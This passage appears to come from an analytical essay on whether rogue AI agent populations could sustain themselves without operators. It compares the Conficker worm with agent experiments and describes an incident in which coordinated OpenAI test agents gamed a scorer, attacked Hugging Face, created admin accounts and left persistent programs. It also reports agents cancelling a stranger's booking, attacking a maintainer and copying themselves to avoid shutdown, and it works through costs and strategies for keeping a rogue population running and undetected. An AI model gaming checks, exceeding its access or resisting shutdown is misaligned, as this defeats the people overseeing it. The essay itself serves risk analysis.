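| October 2009 | Over 7 million | Internet addresses contacting the defenders' servers | eWeek |
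| December 2009 | 6.5 million | Infected "nodes" | DiMino |
| 2013 | 1,824,000 | Detections in the year | Trend Micro |
| 2014 | 288,374 | Detections in the year | Trend Micro |
| September 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Estimated infected machines | Asghari and colleagues |
| 2015 | 298,000 | Detections in the year | Trend Micro |
| 2016 and 2017 | Over 20,000 a month | Detections | Trend Micro |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Internet providers often give the same machine a new address, so counting addresses for even a few days can overstate the number of machines tenfold. The defenders' servers recorded 223 million addresses in 2009 alone. Asghari and colleagues corrected for this, so their estimate of nearly a million machines is the most useful in the table.

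At face value, Conficker's fall from 7 million to 1 million in five years is a net loss of about 3% a month. The real loss was probably slower, because the first number is more inflated than the second. Conficker couldn't fix any faults, yet it shrank more slowly than the copies in the survival arithmetic, which would lose 18% of their number every month before any replacement if each handled 99% of its twenty monthly faults correctly.

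The worm could do this because it had little upkeep to do. The owners of the infected machines paid for the electricity, and the worm had no accounts to keep open and no model to run. It replaced some of its losses by spreading to other unpatched machines, and eWeek noted many new infections in countries such as Brazil. It also turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, so the infected machines stopped changing and it didn't have to adapt. An AI agent could do the same on a machine it controlled, but it couldn't stop model companies, banks or freelance platforms from changing their rules.

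Defenders did little to speed up the decline. Asghari and colleagues found that the national centres several countries had set up to help people clean infected machines had no visible effect on Conficker. The cleanup seemed to be even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm no one controlled wasn't worth contacting customers about.

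But Conficker achieved very little after its authors left. The infected machines kept checking for instructions every day and received none. The worm also stopped improving, because every improvement had come from its authors. The main remaining danger was that other criminals could easily exploit the machines. Asghari and colleagues found that some were also infected with GameOver Zeus, a botnet that police later dismantled.

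An agent that carries its own model weights would find it hard to run on as little computing power as a worm. A worm can sit unnoticed on an old office computer, but in Anthropic's television-box experiment, 15 boxes working together produced less than one token per second. An agent could save resources by running its model only once a month, say, but it would then be slow to notice faults and could do little between runs.

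### Agents with their own money

Truth Terminal became famous in 2024 as an AI that had made itself rich. Andy Ayrey, a developer from New Zealand, trained the chatbot partly on conversations between AI models and gave it an account on X. That summer the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October a stranger created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on one of the bot's running jokes, and the bot promoted it. Within weeks GOAT's total value reached hundreds of millions of dollars. People had sent some GOAT to the bot's wallet, which made the bot a millionaire on paper.

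The bot depended on Ayrey, who approved its posts, looked after its money and kept the software running. He was its operator, because the bot would have stopped posting if he had walked away. Its fortune came from a gift and from tokens other people had given it, and neither was payment for work in the ordinary sense. The tokens were worth their quoted price only while other people wanted to buy them, and selling a large share at once would have pushed the price down.

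Spore.fun, an experiment that began in late 2024, was an attempt to run AI agents without human operators. The agents ran on secure hardware designed to prevent anyone else, including the project's staff, from reading the keys to their wallets. Each agent issued a token and was supposed to pay for its server with the proceeds. An agent that made enough money could create a slightly altered copy of itself, and one that ran out of money would shut down.

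Spore.fun is one of the more relevant experiments because these rules cover payment and replacement. But people wrote the agents' software, started the first agent and maintained the network of secure machines. The income again came from people buying tokens.

It is debatable whether those buyers were funding the agents. Most people who buy a joke token hope to resell it for more, and they are mostly betting on attention. They aren't paying for a service, or donating like the enthusiast who tops up an agent's account because he likes the idea. An agent with its own token gets a lot of attention for being new, but the thousandth would be far less interesting than the first, and all the descendants of a successful agent would compete for the same buyers. Token income is therefore poor evidence that a population could meet the break-even condition for a year, even if one agent earned enough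 in a week to pay its server bill for a decade.

In February 2026, a start-up called Conway Research released Automaton, open-source software for agents that must pay their own running costs. Each agent has a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to buy server time and model calls. It switches to a cheaper model when its balance runs low, and stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent with spare money can pay to start another one. However, a person provides the starting money, and the software was designed around Conway's cloud service, so a decision by Conway could affect every agent that relied on that service.

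The design also doesn't show that the agents can earn enough. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there was still limited evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods in realistic conditions.

### Agents that nobody was watching

Many OpenClaw agents run for long stretches without supervision. The framework has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals to check for tasks. After OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, stories about agents acting on their own were easy to find.

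The most famous stories came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents appeared to found a religion and to discuss hiding their conversations from humans. These posts were weak evidence that the agents were acting independently, because owners could tell their agents what to post and people could pretend to be agents. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents.

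A better-documented case came in February. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent. The agent's blog then carried a post attacking him personally. An anonymous person later came forward as the operator and said they had supervised the agent very little. Outsiders could not fully check how much of the post the agent had produced without direction. But even if it had produced the whole post that way, somebody had set up the agent and was paying for its model.

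Another agent caused trouble while its user was still giving it requests. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled a stranger's reservation. The agent went further than its user expected, but the case doesn't show that it could survive without him.

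Unsupervised agents can do harm, which is a good reason to worry, but that is little evidence about whether they could persist without their operators. An unsupervised agent usually still has a working credit card that pays its bills, a computer that someone keeps switched on, and an account in its owner's name. To test its independence, the owner would have to withdraw all three and see what the agent did.

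### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together far more than any of these. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant each one to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned them began looking for ways to cheat.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found each other through a server meant to supply them with software. They used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues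 found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, although early accounts had reported that they wanted the answers.

The agents divided work much as a large organisation does. The agent that started the main board passed its research to a newer agent with the same task. The successor then handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. Agents that took these jobs often delegated parts of them. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, objecting to a plan or telling others to stop, though they still sometimes came into conflict. They maintained shared tools, including a system that posted to the board when the machines they ran on had been reset.

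A population without operators would need several of these skills. Handing work to a successor preserves knowledge when a copy stops. Some agents also agreed to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One copy in a population could likewise try a risky repair before the rest installed it. Some agents also left behind small programs meant to report to the board after the agents had finished.

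Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of this coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that those agents made mistakes and may have made the coordination sound more impressive than it was.

The agents also all made the same serious mistake. Within hours of starting the board, they found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the answer, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have submitted the answers right away.

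About 95% of the agents ran on the same model. Although there were hundreds of them, they were not protected against a false belief that they all found plausible, and talking to each other seems to have spread it. The agents lost days of work to the mistake, and some crashed or ended their own runs while testing ways to get past a check that apparently did not exist. A population of agents maintaining itself could lose work and members in the same way if they shared a mistaken belief about a fault in their own software.

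### What OpenAI supplied

The agents did not have to pay for anything, because OpenAI provided the model, the servers and the electricity. OpenAI also launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and the existing agents recruited new members for the board from these batches.

Many of the agents' records were millions of tokens long, and analysing them used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI gave the investigators for free. The blog-writing agent that earned $200 in a week would have needed 2,000 such weeks to cover the cost of the analysis, without counting the cost of running the original agents.

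Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at the same time, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. These included the runs of every central coordinator of the attack that they had identified. The coordinators had organised hundreds of other agents for days, but they could not keep themselves running after their runs ended. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, partly because so many runs had ended and partly because the attack had found little of use about the scorer.

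The activity lasted longer than the attack. OpenAI traces the agents' first message board to May. On 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable, and staff took it offline the next day. According to Axios, staff wiped the board without knowing it existed, and the agents found another way to communicate within two days. OpenAI had resumed its tests by then, so it had supplied the agents that built the new board.

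The model behind most of the activity may also have learned from the earlier board, during training, that looking for other agents was worthwhile. OpenAI says it trained the model during the period when agents could use that board, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents did not have to be running for this to work. A population could survive interruptions in a similar way, with each generation using what the last one left, but somebody or something would still have to start the next generation, as OpenAI did every time here.

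OpenAI received an alert that day and stopped the tests on 20 July. It disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it found one more version running on 29 July. The company had missed better opportunities to intervene. In late June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and to a message board, but the on-call team decided it didn't need to stop the tests.

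Nearly ten weeks passed between the first notes in May and the shutdown. This suggests that agents could last without earning money or finding hardware, by hiding inside a company that unknowingly keeps paying for them. They would be like Conficker on an old office computer, but with vastly better hardware. They would also be within reach of people who could turn everything off. The July agents gave no sign of planning for a shutdown. When Wijk and colleagues saw agents reasoning about falsifying their records, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not their human supervisors.

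The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar point about recent incidents, The Indian Express reported in September. They conceded that agents have become better at exploiting weak controls and that companies' controls were worse than the two had expected. But they said that the agents were still trying to complete tasks people had given them, that humans could intervene, and that there is little evidence so far of agents with lasting goals of their own.

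### The one-year standard

Conficker ran for well over a year without anyone repairing or funding it. None of the AI agents described here did.

| Case | Who paid? | Who did the repairs? | What did it depend on? | How long did it last without an operator? | What could it still do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Owners of infected machines | Nobody | Unpatched Windows machines | More than five years | Spread and wait for instructions |
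| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, Andreessen and people who gave it tokens | Ayrey | Ayrey, its model and X | It always had one | Post, and attract money |
| Spore.fun | Mostly people buying tokens | People maintained the platform | Secure servers and demand for tokens | Unclear | Issue tokens and create offspring, by design |
| Unattended OpenClaw agents | Their owners | Their owners, when they noticed a fault | The owner's accounts and usually a hosted model | They still had one | Write code and publish posts |
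| OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | OpenAI, though agents maintained their own tools | OpenAI's servers and models | They always had one | Coordinate a large attack |

The AI agents were far more capable than Conficker but also depended far more on other people. Spore.fun came closest to running without an operator, but a year of token sales on a platform that people maintained would not show whether its agents could earn enough from ordinary work to keep running or repair their own software.

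These cases attracted attention, so they may not be typical. Agents that break into companies or promote a joke currency are likely to end up in the news, but a few dozen agents that did small programming jobs, paid their bills and caused no trouble could run for a long time before anyone realised that they had no operator.

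## Is upkeep the binding constraint?

No known population of AI agents has lasted a year without an operator. This could be because agents are bad at upkeep, or because no population has ever got properly started, even if upkeep is easy. To decide between these explanations, we have to find the binding constraint, which is the requirement whose relaxation would change the outcome while the others stayed the same. If populations would still die out even with agents that were perfect at upkeep, then upkeep is not the binding constraint.

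Here "upkeep" means only the work that an agent could do better with more skill, which is fixing faults, adapting to changes, managing a budget and setting up new copies. Hardware, access to money and accounts, and the efforts of defenders are separate constraints. Under a broader definition that included all payment, repair, replacement and adaptation, nearly any way the population could die out would count as a failure of upkeep, and the sceptic would be right by definition.

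### The argument from upkeep

The sceptical argument has four premises:

1. Upkeep never ends, and the work it involves keeps changing.
2. Agents handle each piece of this work less reliably than a year without an operator requires.
3. Copies share models, software and suppliers, so many of them fail at once.
4. Defenders put more effort into removing a population as it grows or does more harm.

If all four are true, the sceptic concludes, most populations that escape would dwindle and die out, however easy escape became.

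Few people have published the argument in this form. Security specialists who doubt that AI agents could spread usually cite the size of the models or the chance of detection. A 2025 study described by Live Science came a little closer, arguing that an agent's autonomy, persistence, goals and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy of itself.

Qu and colleagues give the best published support for the second premise, because they don't expect scaling alone to make agents reliable over long runs or safe at modifying themselves. They also list a lack of "objective grounding in open-world settings", which roughly means that an agent outside a test often can't reliably tell whether it succeeded. But they don't conclude that self-sustaining agents will fail to appear. They answer the economic objection by writing that economic difficulty may delay such agents without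 ruling them out. They also answer objections about developers' incentives, central control, regulation and rarity, but not the objection that agents may be too unreliable to last.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee does see repair as a major obstacle, but to a much harder goal than running without human operators. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is his debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR about when AI systems could keep their own population growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. One of his main reasons is that a robot is uneconomic if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor, however impressive the prototype was.

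A rogue population could rent servers in buildings that people maintain, so it wouldn't need robots to do the upkeep. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, including those in mines, chip factories and power stations. A rogue population could depend on the same people without any of them operating it.

Part of Lee's argument still applies to software. He recalls that about ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%, which turned out to be very hard to predict. Reliability at upkeep is also very hard to predict, and the difference between 99% and 99.9% can decide whether a copy is likely to survive the year. Agents have improved quickly on tests that they pass about half the time, but we can't infer from that when they will stop making occasional fatal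 mistakes.

### What the sceptic has to assume

Researchers have measured something relevant to each premise, but the sceptic has to extrapolate from each measurement to a situation nobody has observed.

| Premise | What there is evidence for | What the sceptic assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep never ends and keeps changing | The causes of faults at a large cloud service, and sudden changes such as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 | How many serious faults one agent on one server would face in a month |
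| Agents are too unreliable | Failure rates in repair and coding tests | That similar rates apply to a copy looking after its own, simpler software for a year |
| Copies fail together | Copies of one model tend to fail the same tasks | How often a change would stop every copy in a way that none could repair |
| Defenders respond to success | Large operations against harmful botnets | That defenders would respond in the same way to AI agents, including harmless ones |

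The third premise has the best evidence, since several studies using different tasks have found that models make the same mistakes. The second is the most likely to go out of date, because models keep improving.

Even if unreliable copies fail, the population dwindles only if it can't replace them. In the survival arithmetic, copies with 99% reliability could replace their losses far faster than necessary. Unless agents are much less reliable than that, the second premise supports the conclusion only if copies also fail together, defenders remove them quickly, or new copies have nowhere to run.

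### Would an agent that can escape know how to survive?

An agent that breaks out of a well-defended company probably has to plan, debug unfamiliar software and recover from mistakes. It would use the same skills to maintain itself. In Air and colleagues' experiments, newer versions of Claude soon caught up on routine technical work, which suggests that any gap between breaking in and doing that work can close quickly.

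METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

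For those agents, getting started was easier than lasting, as the sceptic would predict. But METR used "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand security and monitoring, so the finding is mainly evidence about detection rather than repair. METR also expected robustness to rise substantially within months, and companies have released stronger models since then. The public can't check all of the evidence, because companies could redact private information and could withdraw from the exercise without saying so.

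A better reason to think that escape doesn't prove competence at upkeep is that an agent can fail to escape many times and needs to succeed only once. If it has a 5% chance of escaping on each attempt, it has a 95% chance of getting out within 60 independent attempts. If the same agent handles each upkeep problem correctly 95% of the time, it has only about a 9% chance of getting through the 48 incidents in the imagined year. These figures exaggerate the difference, since in practice a failed escape might alert the company and a failed repair might get a second try. Even so, an agent that is quite bad at escaping could still get out, and a single copy would then have to be very good at upkeep to last.

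Rohlf expected agents to have more success against the software that confines them than against distant systems, because an agent has direct access to the code and environment around it. By the same reasoning, an agent should find its own server easier to repair than anyone else's, since it can read every file on it. This weakens the case that upkeep is the binding constraint. But the agent can't read the files of the companies that supply its model, server and payments, and many of the changes that stop every copy at once would come from those companies.

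An agent might also be free only because somebody stole or leaked its weights, in which case its freedom is no evidence of how well it would survive.

### Spare copies and shared repairs

A population can survive losing some copies, which answers the second premise well but the third poorly. In the earlier example with a 10% monthly chance of a fatal shared failure, a large population's chance of lasting a year would stay at 28% even if every copy became perfect at ordinary repairs. Halving the monthly risk of a shared failure would raise that chance to 54%.

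This suggests a narrower sceptical claim. For a large population, the hard part of upkeep may be adapting to changes that affect every copy, rather than fixing faults that affect one copy at a time. A low score on a repair benchmark would then support the claim only if the failed repairs were ones that the whole population would need at the same time.

Copies can also pass on repairs, so only one has to find a solution. This could help even with a shared failure, if one copy is still running and can reach or replace the others. Cotra similarly expects AI systems that face an unfamiliar physical task to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error, and a population could do the same.

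But trial and error works only if the copies can tell which trial succeeded, and Cuadron and Gupta's agents often couldn't. After a year of rewriting its own scaffold, a population would also depend on knowledge that no manual contained. Lee raises a similar difficulty about chip factories, where he thinks much of the important knowledge is in workers' heads. The population's notes might be the only record of why a strange setting was there, and a later copy that deleted the setting could break something without understanding why.

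### New attempts and human helpers

Open-weight models change the argument because anyone who downloads the weights can start a population on purpose, so no agent has to escape first. Upkeep then becomes a more important obstacle, as the sceptic says, but people can also try as often as they like.

Suppose each new population has a 1% chance of lasting a year. If 100 people each release one, and their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one lasts. With 500 releases, the chance is more than 99%. Most populations would still die out, as the sceptic says. The chances wouldn't be independent, because populations that use the same model and the same popular scaffold would tend to fail in the same ways. But people who published what went wrong would help the next person do better.

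Rogue agents could also be running all the time even if no single population lasted. If people released one population a week and each survived for ten weeks on average, about ten would be running at any moment, and none would need to meet the one-year standard. For someone dealing with the damage, it would make little difference how long the agents had been running.

Some people expect such agents to remain rare. Qu and colleagues reply that rare things can still matter, as early computer viruses did. This is a fair point about consequences, but it doesn't show that any one population could sustain itself.

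People could also help a population after releasing it. Qu and colleagues think developers may have a financial reason to make agents more independent, because an agent that can move between platforms is less likely to lose its income if one platform closes its account. A helper might spend an hour a month renewing an account, checking the backups and undoing a bad update. This could remove several of the population's worst problems, because the helper has a passport and a bank account and can still work on a problem when every copy of the agent is down.

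By the one-year standard, such a person is an operator, so the population isn't sustaining itself. This matters for stopping the population, even if it may seem like a technicality to its victims. The threat of arrest may well deter the person renewing an agent's accounts, although Rohlf observes that it won't deter the agent itself.

### Rohlf's case from resources

In his 2024 essay, Rohlf treats resources as the main obstacle. He argues that before an agent can replicate, it needs processing power, storage and memory, along with money to pay for them. It can get these through legitimate work, through crime, or by exploiting security flaws to run on other people's machines. He mentions software and hardware failures as a reason an agent might copy itself, but doesn't argue that they would gradually shrink a population.

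Rohlf concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term because engineers could confine agents well and the models were limited. He wrote that to "genuinely seize control", an AI would need either sophisticated, real-time exploitation skills that no existing model had, or the reasoning to generate and allocate its own income.

Air and colleagues' results and the attack on Hugging Face have made Rohlf's claim about exploitation out of date. He had acknowledged that future models might learn this kind of exploitation. He had also called an agent breaking out of its own confinement a more tangible short-term concern than attacks on distant systems. OpenAI's agents broke out of their confinement and also attacked distant systems.

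Rohlf's claim about income has held up better, since there is still no public evidence of an agent paying its full costs for a year. He was optimistic that legitimate work could cover those costs, but he doubted that it could pay for training new models, so a population living on such work would have to wait for someone else to release better ones.

He also says computer worms became less common after the 2000s because owners now install security patches sooner, the machines on the internet are more varied, and defenders coordinate during outbreaks. He expects AI to help defenders much more than attackers. If he is right, machines that an agent could hijack will become scarcer, and hardware will become a tighter constraint even as agents get better at everything else.

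### Hardware, detection and motive

To run a capable model, a rogue population has to compete for hardware with everyone else who wants to run one. A company with a bank account and a better model can usually earn more from the same chip, so it can pay more rent. The cheap machines that nobody watches can't run the models that would be best at upkeep. Hardware is therefore also a strong candidate for the binding constraint, since it limits how skilled the copies can be.

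Money and identity matter mainly to agents that rent servers or pay for model calls, while detection matters more to agents on hijacked devices.

People who expect replication to become hard to stop are mostly talking about detection and removal. Futurism quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, as saying that we are "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers around the world. Zhou and Freeman argue that there would be no central point to shut off. Neither argument addresses whether the copies could keep themselves working. Ladish and the sceptic could both be right, because a population that nobody could shut down might still fail through its own faults.

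There is some evidence that models will take resources or try to avoid shutdown without an instruction to replicate, though perhaps none would try to sustain itself. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said that an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, Live Science reports. Futurism mentions a simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive when it learned it was about to be shut down.

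METR's researchers found a more ordinary motive, reporting that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes this to companies training models to be very aggressive about solving problems, or at least about convincing people that they have solved them. An agent with this tendency might grab extra computing power to finish a task, but it would lose that motive once it finished or gave up, perhaps within hours. A population needs a longer-lasting goal to sustain itself for a year.

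Someone could give the agents a motive. Qu and colleagues assume that the developer sets a goal, such as long-term survival or steady income, and that the agents keep it. Motive is therefore unlikely to be the binding constraint for an open-weight model that a person launches deliberately, although copies might still refuse their instructions, as many did in Air and colleagues' third round. Motive could easily be the binding constraint for a frontier model that would have to decide on its own to leave.

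### Three test cases

The definition of a binding constraint can give an awkward answer when two problems are each enough to end a population. Fixing only one changes nothing, so neither counts as binding alone. Conversely, both count as binding when fixing either one would be enough for the population to survive. Both situations occur in the cases below, which assume that the agents already have a lasting goal.

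| Case | With perfect upkeep | With free hardware and money | With no defenders | Likely binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model with stolen weights | Still expensive and closely pursued | Still closely pursued | Could probably pay for a few servers | Detection |
| Mid-sized open-weight model on rented servers | Still short of money and accounts | Limited mainly by upkeep | Still short of money | Money and accounts, then upkeep |
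| Small model on household devices | Could probably last | Could run a better model | Still unable to replace its own losses | Upkeep and hardware |

**A frontier model with stolen weights** would be better at upkeep than the others, since the best models score highest on the repair benchmarks. But however well it maintained itself, it would still need expensive hardware, and its developer and probably several governments would search for it after the theft.

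A model this large would have trouble finding the thousands of computers Ladish mentions. At the prices used earlier, 1,000 servers with eight H100s each would cost between $480,000 and $768,000 a day. A ransom payment of $5 million, Rohlf's average for 2024, would pay for about a week to ten days, and a string of such crimes would intensify the search for the model. A few servers would cost much less, and if nobody were looking for the model, it could probably earn enough to keep them running through skilled work or crime. Detection therefore seems to be the binding constraint here, although a very large model might also struggle to find suitable servers.

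The sceptical argument is weakest in this case. The fourth premise does nearly all the work, and the second does very little.

Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model that copied itself across four countries, can run on one rented data-centre GPU for $1 to $2 an hour. Running it continuously would cost about $170 to $340 a week, so an agent that earned $200 a week might not cover even its rent. It could also lose its accounts if a host or payment company asked for identification. Perfect upkeep would not solve either problem, so money and accounts are tighter constraints than upkeep.

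A shortage of money is unusually easy to fix in this case, though. Renting one GPU for a year costs about $8,800 to $17,500. Someone could put that amount in a cryptocurrency wallet, start the agent with a host that accepts such payments, and have no further involvement. The agent could then run for a year without earning anything. Ten copies would need about $88,000 to $175,000.

Upkeep would become the binding constraint for those copies, at least while they stayed quiet enough for the hosts to ignore them. They would have computing and money, so they would die out only if they mishandled enough faults or failed to adapt to a change. A model of this size would probably be much worse at live repairs than the models that lead the benchmarks. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for a population that somebody has paid for in advance, and testing it on such a population would be fairly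 cheap.

Copies of a small model running on household devices would pay no rent and attract little attention from the devices' owners. The Conficker worm survived for years on neglected machines, so a population that could replace its losses might last a long time too. Small models can't currently replace lost copies reliably, as Anthropic's eight-device test showed.

Better upkeep would probably change the outcome. Better hardware probably would too, because a device with more memory could run a larger model that makes fewer mistakes. Removing the defenders wouldn't help much, since the copies would still break down faster than they could make new ones. Upkeep is a binding constraint in this case, but partly because the hardware is so poor.

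This could change soon if Zhou and Freeman's forecast for small models is right. If those models also become good at repair, whether such a population survives will depend mainly on how quickly people clean or replace their infected devices. People were slow to do this even after police took control of the GameOver Zeus botnet.
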